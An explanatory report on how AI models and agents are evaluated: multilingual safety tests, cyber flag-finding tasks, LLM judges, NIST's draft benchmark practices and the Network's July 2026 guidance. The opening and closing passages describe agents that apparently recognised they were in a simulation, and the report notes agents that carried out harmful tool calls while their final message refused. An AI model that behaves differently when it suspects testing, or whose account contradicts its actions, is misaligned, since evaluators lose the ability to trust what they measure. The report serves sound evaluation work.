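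Agents sometimes seemed to recognize that they were in a simulation. One that was asked to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number did so, and added that such simulations should be used responsibly. Testers therefore can't tell whether it would have refused in a real setting.

### Two judges for the agents

This time the members used two LLM judges. On average, Model C disagreed with the annotators on about 23 per cent of tasks and Model D on about 28 per cent. In some languages the rates reached 36 and 41 per cent. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These rates are higher than in February, but the judges, models and tasks were all different, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

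An agent's record gives a judge more chances to make mistakes, because the judge has to read the request, every tool call and the final message, and these may conflict. Korea's testers saw some agents warn against a task and then do it, and others run a harmful tool and then refuse in their last message. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partial compliance, but some judges passed it.

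France found a fault in the judges' instructions, which told them to work out whether the user was malicious, even though the testers already knew this because they had chosen the task. In one case, a judge classed a transfer of money out of stolen accounts as harmless and graded the agent on that basis. France wrote a shorter prompt that didn't ask judges to assess the user's intent, and tried it on another model.

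The counting method also varied. The headline rates exclude replies that the annotators could not classify. Australia's section on Mandarin reports disagreement rates for Model D of 45 per cent on fraud and 65 per cent on leaks, both above the headline maximum of 41 per cent. It attributes some of the disagreement on leaks to unclassifiable replies.

### Cyber tasks and their settings

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber strand on two open models, E and F. In each task the agent had to find a "flag", a hidden string of text, by decoding a file or breaking into a system. The tasks came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 at a professional level, and Intercode has 79, which were much easier for both models. With the ordinary prompt, Model E solved about 68 per cent of Intercode and 11 per cent of Cybench, and Model F solved about 57 and 8 per cent respectively.

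The three teams first ran a shared baseline and then changed one setting at a time. The UK AI Security Institute does not say which institute ran which variation.

| Setting | Baseline | Variations | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million | Almost none |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values |
| Prompt | Ordinary | Two versions with more guidance on reasoning | None significant |
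| Tools | Bash (a command line) and Python | One of the two removed | None significant |
| Attempts per task | 10 | Fewer, by calculation | Scores became steadier up to about 5 |

Doubling the token limit hardly increased the number of Cybench tasks Model E solved, although it had run out of tokens on about 81 per cent of its failed attempts. It mostly repeated itself, and in 55 per cent of its attempts at least two consecutive reasoning steps were nearly identical. Model F more often gave up early, and there is no Cybench result for it at the higher limit. Neither model gained much beyond a million tokens, though a more capable agent might.

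Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses the next token. In the detailed analysis, Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39 per cent between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F's hardly changed. The list of key findings and the UK AI Security Institute's online summary both reverse the two models. The detailed figures suggest that the mistake is in the list.

The teams attributed the difference to two other settings, which rule out unlikely tokens before the model chooses one. These were on for Model F and off for Model E, so a temperature of 1.15 allowed Model E far more randomness. Two institutes that both reported "temperature 1.15" could therefore have run quite different tests.

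The number of attempts mattered more than the small effects in the table suggest. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. The score on each of these tasks depends on how the tester counts repeated attempts.

Based on these runs, the members suggested that testers try out settings on a few tasks for each model, set the token limit beyond the point where more tokens help, and check that every task can be solved. The Network issued its joint guidance a year later.

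### Why agent tests are hard to compare

In an arithmetic test, the model gets a question and writes one reply. An agent acts inside a computer environment, so the test includes everything in that environment, including the files, installed programs, internet connection and time allowed.

A list of tools is not enough to describe an agent's test environment. When the teams removed the Python tool, the agents ran Python from the command line, because the program was still installed, and when the teams removed the command line, the agents reached it through Python. Two institutes could therefore list different tools and run nearly the same test, or list the same tools but have different underlying environments.

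Agents also fail in more ways, all of which receive the same score. Model E tended to loop and Model F tended to give up, which suggests that they need different remedies. Finding out how an agent failed takes a lot of reading. The baseline alone has 2,380 transcripts (119 tasks × 10 attempts × 2 models), and failed attempts in the ordinary runs averaged 133 messages.

The teams used keyword searches and LLM scans, which introduced their own errors. They reported hallucination, meaning false or unjustified statements, in 48 per cent of successful attempts. But in one of their examples, an agent offered a flag "as a long shot", which is an honest guess.

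### A wrong file name and a lower score

In Task 79 of Intercode, the agent is told to break an encryption scheme using two files, `public-key.txt` and `encrypt.txt`. The second file is actually named `encrypt.py`, so an agent that follows the instructions gets the message "No such file or directory". The UK AI Security Institute blames this mistake for four failures in ten attempts.

Suppose the agent solved the task on its other six attempts, and would have solved it every time with the right file name. It would then score 60 per cent on the task instead of 100. The benchmark score is the average over 79 tasks, so it would fall by 0.4/79, or about half a percentage point.

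Task 7 could lower scores more. The agent had to download a file, but its environment could not find the web address, although the file opened in an ordinary browser. Both agents failed all ten attempts, which lowers each score by up to 1/79, or 1.3 points. The same models might have earned those points at an institute whose environment had a working connection.

A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of such bugs in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. The bugs did not necessarily cause all those failures, because the agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways, and a search for "Timeout" can also pick up an agent's own slow calculation.

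Still, the share is large enough to cast doubt on the ranking. If every flagged attempt had succeeded, Model E's Intercode score would rise from 67.5 to about 72 per cent and Model F's from 56.5 to about 74. That is an extreme assumption, and the scores and the bug count come from runs at slightly different temperatures. But a tester would need to read the flagged transcripts before saying that Model E is better at these tasks.

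The members suggested that testers consider leaving out the affected tasks. This removes the unfair failures but also shortens the benchmark, so its scores are no longer directly comparable with those of an institute that kept all 79 tasks.

### What outside readers cannot check

The February report names the two models tested but does not identify which is Model A and which is Model B. The July report does not name its models. The members stressed that they were studying methods and not ranking products, which does not require identifying the models.

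The reports are less useful for some purposes because they do not name the models tested. The two models in the February report differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili for some kinds of harm, but a Kenyan bank choosing between them could not find out from the report which was safer. Readers of the July report cannot compare its Cybench scores with published ones, judge how close the models were to the frontier, or find out which model was sensitive to temperature. According to Japan's section, its Models A, B and C may not be the same as those in the main text.

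The small number of tasks also makes the scores imprecise. A pass rate of 57 per cent on 156 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, and the teams ran each task only once per language. On the 25 tasks with a harmless but risky request, a single task changes the score by 4 points. Many of the gaps between languages are 4 points or less.

Using the same data, Korea compared the agents' results on each task in English and Korean. The agents passed in English but failed in Korean in 50 cases, and did the reverse in 9. Because the task is the same in both languages, its difficulty largely cancels out, so this comparison is better evidence of a gap between the languages than two separate averages. It still can't separate the model's weakness in Korean from flaws in the translation.

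Outsiders can repeat part of the February work because Singapore put the prompts in Moonshot's public code repository and anyone can download both models.

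## The United States' draft practices for benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2

The Network learned how to test by running the same tests in several countries, and CAISI learned by testing frontier models with the American companies that build them. On 30 January 2026, CAISI published draft advice based on this work and on measurement research, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers benchmark tests that software can run and grade, for both language models and agents.

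NIST AI 800-2 is a draft set of voluntary practices that CAISI wrote for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. NIST describes automated benchmarks as a common tool that may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

By working with developers, CAISI saw how tests of the newest models go wrong, which few outsiders get to see. But this means the practices draw on work with the same companies whose models testers will use them to judge. Everyone else could influence the text mainly through the comment period.

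### Sixty days for comments

American agencies often write guidelines by publishing a draft, inviting comments from the public, and revising the text. The comment period for AI 800-2 ran for 60 days, until 31 March. CAISI asked what was missing or wrong, which practices were established and which were only emerging, and when other kinds of test would work better. It wanted to hear from people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement staff, as well as from those who write them.

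CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, though it warned that they might be subject to public disclosure. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out whether a change in the text began with a developer, a university or a campaign group. NIST has handled other drafts more openly. Submissions on NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a testing standard were to become part of the public record. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) said that the agency might release the comments on a draft of August 2026. American agencies generally have to respond to significant comments when they make binding rules, but they don't have to for voluntary guidance.

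NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 by late November 2026, and its call for comments did not mention a reporting template. It had promised guidelines on other kinds of evaluation, and on 24 November it released a draft on one of them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. FedScoop explains uplift as the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term an executive order now tells agencies to use instead of artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov.

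Other bodies drew on the draft before it was final. In December 2025 CAISI hosted members of the Network and industry representatives in San Diego to discuss good practice. On 13 February, two weeks into the comment period, NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus from that meeting reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. The Network's document of July 2026 still links to the initial draft. Anyone who persuaded CAISI to change a practice after March would therefore have had to persuade the Network as well.

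Government purchasing could also push companies to follow the practices, even though they are voluntary. CAISI is helping the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a platform where federal agencies try out AI models, to select and interpret benchmarks. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the two bodies plan guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt. If those checklists follow AI 800-2, companies that want to sell to federal agencies will have a commercial reason to follow it too.

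### From objective to report

CAISI divides the work into three stages: choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

In the first stage, testers should decide what they want to know before they pick a benchmark. One choice is whether they care about a model's average behaviour or its extremes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes CAISI's reason: "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The Network faced the same choice in the 2024 pilot, when different prompts gave a range of scores.

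For the second stage, CAISI gives four principles for designing a protocol: comparability, validity outside the test, cost control, and good model performance. These can conflict. For example, a single fixed prompt makes results easier to compare but may keep some models from performing well. CAISI therefore emphasizes documenting the settings, including the number of trials per question. The two invented institutes with the chemistry questions could have explained the difference in their results at once if both had recorded this number. CAISI also discusses sensitivity analyses, in which testers change a setting to see how much the score changes. The Network did this with its cyber tasks in July 2025.

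In the third stage, CAISI suggests that testers consider reporting the result on each question as well as the total. Two testers who both report 83 per cent may have lost marks on different questions, which only the results for each question would show. CAISI lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In the 2024 pilot, the teams had to read transcripts to find Singapore's 83 lost answers. CAISI also cautions that a statistical margin may leave out the effects of prompt format and test environment, so testers should qualify their claims.

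CAISI treats the number of trials as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty and does not set a single figure. The practices therefore make it easier to find out why two scores differ, but they do not make the tests the same.

### Is 87 better than 83?

Even when two tests are run the same way, a higher score may be luck. Suppose Models A and B each answer the same 100 questions once, and A gets 83 right and B gets 87.

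The formula from the 2024 pilot gives a standard error of 3.8 points for A and 3.4 for B. The usual confidence interval extends two standard errors either side of the score. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95 per cent of these intervals should contain the true value. But this method fails for scores near 0 or 100 per cent. A model that gets 100 out of 100 has a standard error of zero, even though its true ability is still uncertain.

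The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a share *p* of *n* questions, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval is about 74 to 89 per cent for Model A and 79 to 92 per cent for Model B. A perfect score would give 96 to 100.

The intervals for A and B overlap, but overlap alone doesn't settle the matter. Scores of 80 and 90 out of 100 also have overlapping intervals, although the gap between them is two standard errors, which is about where statisticians usually start to take a difference seriously. It is better to test the gap itself. Its standard error combines those of the two scores:

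√(3.8² + 3.4²) ≈ 5.0 points

The 4-point gap between A and B is therefore about 0.8 standard errors. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 43 per cent of the time. A tester would need around 610 questions for a 4-point gap at this level to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

This calculation treats the scores as if each model had answered its own set of questions. Since both answered the same 100, a tester with item-level results can compare them question by question and ignore the questions on which they agree. The evidence for B is strongest if it solved everything A solved and four more. If the models were equal, each of those four disagreements would be like a coin toss, and four tosses land the same way one time in eight, so even this is weak evidence. Korea had far more disagreements to analyze when it compared agents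 in English and Korean.

### These questions, or questions of this kind

A benchmark score of 83 can describe a model's performance on the questions in the set or on all possible questions similar to them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. NIST published the report as AI 800-3 in February, while it was collecting comments on AI 800-2.

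For example, suppose Model A always solves 77 of the 100 questions, always fails 11, and has an even chance on the other 12. Its expected score is 77 + 6 = 83. If the tester only cares about these 100 questions, the 12 uncertain ones are the only source of error, and the standard error is √(12 × ¼), or 1.7 points. If the tester wants to know about questions of this kind in general, the random selection of the questions adds error, and the standard error rises to 3.8 points.

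| What the tester wants to know | Standard error after one run | Standard error after ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 questions | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Accuracy on questions of this kind | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |

After ten runs, the tester knows fairly precisely how Model A does on these 100 questions. The repeated runs add little information about how it would do on other questions, because the sample is still only 100 questions.

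NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, explains that the ordinary formula gives the larger figure, so a tester who uses it for benchmark accuracy overstates the uncertainty. It also notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Models A and B could be such a pair. If B also had 12 questions with an even chance of a right answer, the 4-point gap would be about five standard errors after ten runs of each model, but B's lead could still come from a few questions that happened to suit it.

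The right measure depends on the purpose. The institutes in the 2024 pilot all used the same questions, so benchmark accuracy was the relevant measure, and their published margins were too wide for comparing results on that basis. A tester checking a model for dangerous chemistry knowledge usually wants generalized accuracy, since an attacker won't keep to the benchmark's questions. But generalizing assumes that the questions represent the wider field. If the experts who wrote them avoided the most dangerous topics, even a narrow interval would not show how accurate the model is on those topics.

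### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, a statistical method that is well established in other fields but that AI testers seldom use. It estimates how able each language model is and how hard each question is. In a simple version,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the language model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the question. A language model with an ability of 2 has an even chance on a question of difficulty 2. Its chance rises to 88 per cent at difficulty 0 and falls to 12 per cent at difficulty 4. The method is "mixed" because it treats ability as a fixed number and the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions. That larger population is what allows the tester to draw conclusions about questions outside the benchmark.

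Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 frontier models, using three benchmarks. The GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower confidence intervals, so testers could get more precision from the same data. But they have to make more assumptions, for example about how the difficulties are spread. Testers can check these assumptions in some ways, but a badly specified GLMM could still give them false confidence.

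The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were especially difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different things, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

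Institutes that want to share a protocol but keep their questions secret would each write their own questions, and experts would presumably try to match the difficulty. The GPQA-Diamond result suggests that the experts' judgement may not be good enough. The institutes could check the match by running the same group of models on both sets of questions, though somebody would then need access to both sets or to the results on each question.

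A GLMM can also separate variation between questions from variation within a question, which occurs when a model gets the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. In one comparison, a group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" tests whether models can judge if arguments are logically valid. Performance varied more between questions on the penguin task and more between runs of the same question on the logic task. Extra questions would therefore do more to steady the score on the penguin task, while extra runs would do more on the logic task.

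### An agent that succeeds seven times in ten

The Princeton researchers' objection to AI 800-2 centres on the difference between inconsistent and consistent failure. They approve of its structure but argue that CAISI concentrates on capability and gives too little attention to reliability, which NIST treats as a foundation of trustworthy AI in its own risk management framework.

Two agents with the same accuracy score can differ in how consistently they complete each task. Suppose each agent has ten tasks and an average success rate of 70 per cent. One always completes the same seven tasks and always fails the other three, so its owner can give it the seven and keep the three for staff. The other has a 70 per cent chance of completing each task. It will complete a given task five times in a row only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), so its owner cannot safely leave any task to it.

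Princeton University's researchers want testers to measure four things besides accuracy:

- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness to reworded requests, changed data formats and technical faults
- predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures do

The evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled service timeouts well but failed when someone phrased the same request differently.

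The researchers ask CAISI to make repeated runs a basic requirement for protocols, and they use five runs per task. In the Network's cyber exercise, scores also became steadier up to about five attempts. Five runs of an agent take about five times the computing of one, and rewording every request multiplies that again. A testing body with a fixed budget would have to use fewer tasks, which would make its estimate of generalized accuracy less precise. CAISI left this trade-off to testers, and a single rule seems unlikely to suit both a short quiz and an agent task that runs for hours.

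The case for transcripts is easier to accept. The researchers had a language model check agents' transcripts from a simulated customer service job for violations of fixed rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which a final score would not have revealed. CAISI presents transcripts mainly as a way to make results reproducible, but the researchers want it to call them a prerequisite for testing agents' safety. That would be awkward for tests involving weapons, where the transcripts themselves are dangerous.

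The researchers also found that faulty benchmarks distort reliability scores more than accuracy scores. If an agent is sure of a correct answer and the answer key is wrong, the tester will mark the agent as overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had checked, predictability improved for almost every agent. They call their findings preliminary and acknowledge using a limited set of benchmarks. But the argument that accuracy hides unreliability doesn't depend on those findings, because it follows from the arithmetic.

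### Harms that nobody set out to measure

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations argue that the most important decisions come in the first stage, when testers choose what to measure. Two institutes could agree on a model's accuracy and both fail to notice that it discriminates.

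NFHA had tried the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers by race when they recommend houses. A tester can give a model two buyers who differ only in race and compare the neighbourhoods it suggests. Lawyers call a difference in those suggestions disparate treatment. Disparate impact is a difference in outcomes between groups when the model applies the same rule to everyone. The organisations want CAISI to add both to the objectives for systems used in areas such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice, and to classify discriminatory output as worst-case behaviour that testers must assess.

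The organisations also point to a lack of suitable benchmarks and ask NIST to help develop new ones. A model may do well on existing tests because those tests leave out many kinds of discrimination. They list this problem under contamination, but it is a gap in coverage, and keeping the questions secret would not fix it.

Some of NFHA's practical findings apply to any automated test. Staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The organisation also worried that a provider might withdraw the LLM judge, which would break the test. A testing body that switched judges could not be sure that its new scores were comparable with earlier ones.

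Several of the requests go beyond what AI 800-2 could do. The organisations want NIST to "require" certain assessments, but the document is voluntary. They also ask for monitoring after a system is in use, which is separate from benchmark testing. Their main request is within the document's scope, because CAISI already advises testers on how to set objectives and could name discrimination as one to consider. This would be a modest change, though CAISI might reply that a general guide can't list every harm.

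Readers can see these two comments because the organisations posted them on their own websites. Until CAISI publishes a final version, readers will have little evidence of whether it accepted either argument.

### Tests made to measure

NIST's draft of August 2026, AI 200-2, sets out the TEVV-Athlon framework, a four-stage method for designing an assessment around what an organisation wants to learn about its own system. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method produces a set of "Events" and "Tools" for collecting data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST intends the framework for all kinds of AI, from older statistical models to agents, and took comments until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

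Tailoring an assessment to one organisation makes its results harder to compare with another organisation's. If a hospital and a bank each design an assessment of the same model, their scores will differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. The hospital can still compare three models fairly if it runs its assessment the same way on each.

How much is lost when assessors work differently depends on what the assessment is for. In its 2025 outline, NIST defines validation as checking that a product meets the requirements of a particular use, which the assessor has to know in advance, so a hospital's validation ought to differ from a bank's. NIST defines testing as measuring a characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, so differences between assessors are a nuisance. The outline avoids detailed technical rules because NIST considers the field too changeable to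 standardise them yet.

Governments need to know whether one frontier model is more dangerous than another or than its predecessor, so they need some tests that stay the same. An organisation could combine the two approaches by including a common benchmark among its Events, running it under a fixed protocol and reporting that score separately. The hospital and the bank could then compare their results on the common benchmark and keep the rest of their assessments private. NIST's hidden-data programme offers common data, metrics and scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, although its first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety.

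## The ten-member guidance of July 2026

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, guidance on automated tests of language models, on behalf of its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAISI, a single national body, wrote the American draft on much the same subject, AI 800-2. *Best Practice* is meant to complement that draft and to give third-party testers more specific advice, for example on capability elicitation.

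### How ten members reached one text

The Network's work builds on a statement of intent from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, founded the Network in November 2024.

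Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the Network considered doing the same. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reported in July that members had discussed a new name at a meeting in Canada, but some had opposed it and the proposal had failed. In December, at a meeting in San Diego alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, the members changed the name from the "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" to the "International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not explain how the members had settled their disagreement. Britain replaced the United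 States as head of the Network, with the title of Network Coordinator.

The members also used the San Diego meeting to discuss good testing practice with researchers and AI companies. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which appear in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Britain undertook to lead the work of turning the list into detailed guidance. It developed some of the eight points much further than others:

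| Agreed in February 2026 | Treatment in the July guidance |
|---|---|
| Set a clear objective before testing | A section of its own |
| Be open about methods, so that others can repeat the test | Detailed advice on logs, versions and settings |
| Match the effort to get good answers from the model to the purpose | A step-by-step procedure |
| Check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts | A section on debugging |
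| Make results valid, with estimates of uncertainty and realistic conditions | Advice in several sections |
| Describe each evaluation separately in the report | No specific advice |
| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | No specific advice |
| Consider different languages and cultures | One mention of languages, in the introduction |

The last gap is surprising because the members spent much of 2025 testing models in ten languages and learned a good deal about how translation distorts a test. Third-party testers will find none of these lessons in the guidance.

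The five open questions were what testers should prioritise, what they should share, how flexible report templates should be, how to test whole AI systems, and whether evaluations should use "risk models". A risk model is a theory of how what a tester measures could lead to real-world harm. Three members later wrote posts on these questions: Singapore on testing systems, France on priorities, and Canada on sharing information.

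The members completed the guidance around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, held alongside another AI research conference, ICML. Little is public about how they agreed on the wording. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that Australia contributed through its AI Safety Institute, but none of the British, American or Australian announcements describes a vote, a public consultation or a point that any member conceded. Twelve of the 27 entries in the bibliography give an access date, which is always 27 March 2026, but the bibliography also lists works from April and May. The drafters were therefore probably at work by the end of March and kept adding to the text.

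The members also had different reasons for wanting a shared text. Britain presented trust in AI as necessary for adoption. NIST said CAISI takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Governments with such different aims would probably find it easier to agree on how to keep a test log than on what score makes a model too dangerous to release. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

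### When two models need different prompts

The Network divides the problem of comparability into two parts: how testers score a model's answers and how they obtain them. Testers should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. How far they should also fix the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

Suppose a tester asks Models P and Q 100 questions, using two prompts. The plain prompt contains only the question. The structured prompt sets out the question under headings and includes an instruction to work through it in stages.

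| | Plain prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 70 correct | 61 correct |
| Model Q | 52 correct | 74 correct |

A company whose staff will type bare questions should test both models with the plain prompt, and it will find that P scores 18 points higher. But a safety tester may want to know what each model could do for a determined attacker, who would try several prompts and keep the best. That tester should compare the models' best scores, which are 70 for P and 74 for Q. A tester who used only the plain prompt would wrongly conclude that Q was much less capable than P, and perhaps that it needed weaker safeguards.

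The scoring rule has to be the same in either case. If ten of P's 30 wrong answers were half right, and only P's grader gave half marks, P would score 75 and overtake Q even though neither model had changed.

The Network's rule settles a disagreement that recurs in the earlier cases. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes got three different scores for Llama on the same reading test because each used its own prompt. Under the July rule, they could have kept their own prompts to find out the best that Llama could do, but they would have needed a shared prompt to check whether they could reproduce each other's results.

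Testers who adapt the prompt to each model still have to show that they put equal effort into every one. The Network asks them to record every change, why they made it and how it affected the result, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. It does not ask them to spend the same number of attempts or hours on each model. A reader of the records could notice unequal effort, but would not know what score the model that got less effort might have reached with more.

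### Tuning on some questions and scoring on others

Besides changing the wording of prompts, testers can elicit a model's capabilities by giving it tools, having it produce several answers and choose the best, or having several copies of it criticise one another. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* reports research in which such techniques improved a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

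Elicitation can also go too far. A tester may overfit the prompt, which means fitting it so closely to one set of questions that it works less well on others. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation. Its remedy, which draws on the British protocol, is to divide the questions into three sets that do not overlap:

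- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, which testers use to try things out by hand and see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, on which they compare prompts and settings.
- A final set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which they do not look at until they have finished tuning, and which alone supplies the published score.

With 200 questions, a tester might use 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score.

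The final set keeps lucky prompt choices from inflating the published score. Suppose the tester tries ten prompts on the 146 tuning questions, and all ten have a true success rate of 70 per cent. Each score has a standard error of 3.8 points, so some prompts will look better than others by luck. If luck affected each prompt independently, the best of the ten would score about 76 per cent on average. The real inflation would be smaller, because all ten prompts are tested on the same questions and share some of their luck, but a tester who published the winning score would still overstate what the model can do. On the 50 unseen questions, the same prompt should score about 70 per cent.

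The price is a less precise result. At a score of 70 per cent, the standard errors are

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 6.5 points on the 50 final questions

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.2 points on all 200

The usual 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 57 to 83 on the final set, compared with 64 to 76 on the full set. If two models each answered 50 questions, a tester would need a gap of about 18 points to be reasonably sure that it wasn't luck, or 9 points if they answered all 200. Comparing the models question by question could reduce both figures, but the smaller set would still require a larger gap.

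If the final set is a quarter of the benchmark, a tester who wants it to have the precision of 200 questions needs 800 in all. Having experts write that many questions about weapons could be very expensive. The problem is worst for small benchmarks such as Cybench, which the Network used for its cyber tests in 2025. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so the final set would have 10, and each would move the score by 10 percentage points.

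The Network says in a footnote that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. With 2,000 questions, for example, a tester could tune on 150 and keep about 1,850 for the final score, which would bring the standard error down to about 1.1 points. The Network does not discuss cross-validation, which testers with a small benchmark could use. They would tune on three-quarters of the questions, score on the rest, and repeat this until every question had served in a final set. This would recover some of the lost precision, but the tester would have to tune the prompt four times and might end up with four different prompts.

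How hard testers should push a model depends on whose use of it they want to understand. The AI Security Institute points out in its own protocol that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A lone amateur may type a simple question, while a well-funded group may run several copies of a model together. A tester could therefore measure the model at both levels of effort and publish a score for each kind of attacker. The Network likewise says that elicitation does not always mean looking for the upper limit of a model's ability.

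In the 2024 pilot, the institutes discussed registering their protocols before running the model. The July glossary calls this preregistration and describes it as best practice. The glossary entry even includes approval of a draft report before testers get access to the model. But the term appears only in the glossary, and none of the steps in the main text includes preregistration.

### Versions, logs and providers

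When two testers get different scores, they need good records to find out why. The Network recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the prompts, the settings and the exact version of the testing code. It also recommends keeping the LLM judge's logs and labeling every run as a trial, a tuning run or a final run, so that no one later mistakes a tuning score for a final one.

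The Network suggests giving the code version numbers such as 1.0.0. The first number changes when testers redesign the evaluation, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. Under this scheme, Singapore's repair of its arithmetic test in the 2024 pilot, which raised the score by 6.3 points, would have been a change from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1. Results from versions that differ only in the last number may therefore not be comparable.

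Test results can also depend on which company runs the model. Several cloud providers may offer the same open model, but some may store its numbers at lower precision or limit it to shorter texts, which can weaken it without any visible sign. The Network therefore wants testers to name the provider and compare early results with the developer's scores or other published ones.

It recommends using the exploratory set for this check, which seems a poor choice if the set has only two to five questions. A model that gets 90 per cent of questions right will answer all five correctly about 59 per cent of the time, and a damaged copy that gets 80 per cent right will do so about 33 per cent of the time. With five questions, a tester can detect a model that is producing nonsense, but not one that has lost ten points. On the 146 tuning questions, a ten-point drop would be about four standard errors,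 which a tester could hardly miss.

Some variation will remain even if everybody uses the same provider and settings. Testers often set the temperature to zero to make a model's answers repeatable, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that answers can still vary, for instance because of how a provider batches different users' requests. It therefore recommends running each question several times and, like CAISI, lets the tester choose how many.

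### Checking the judge

The members saw in 2025 how an LLM judge can go wrong. They now recommend that whenever testers replace human graders with automatic ones, they check the automatic grades against human grades on a representative sample. Testers can also use several judges or measure how often the judges agree. A simple rule may be better where it can mark the answer, because an LLM judge may grade the same answer differently on another run.

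The guidance also mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for correcting a judge's errors. The judge grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the tester adjusts the judge's overall result by the average difference between the two sets of grades in that sample. Japan's figures from February 2025 show how it could work. People accepted 319 of 400 replies, while the judge accepted 359, ten percentage points more. If the same judge then accepted 90 per cent of 5,000 similar replies, the tester would subtract ten points and report 80 per cent.

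This makes the overall score more accurate, but does not identify the harmful replies the judge missed. It also works only if the sample resembles the rest of the replies. A sample of English replies would reveal little about the judge's errors in Telugu.

The Network also warns that testers who want to automate grading may end up choosing tests that are easy for a machine to score over tests of what they set out to measure. For example, a tester who wanted to know whether a model could plan a chemical synthesis might settle for a multiple-choice quiz on the names of reagents. The Network wants testers to decide deliberately whether to grade automatically, and sees automated tests as a good baseline to combine with human review.

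### Signs that a model knows it is being tested

A model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests it is being tested, and some agents in the Network's 2025 exercise seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation.

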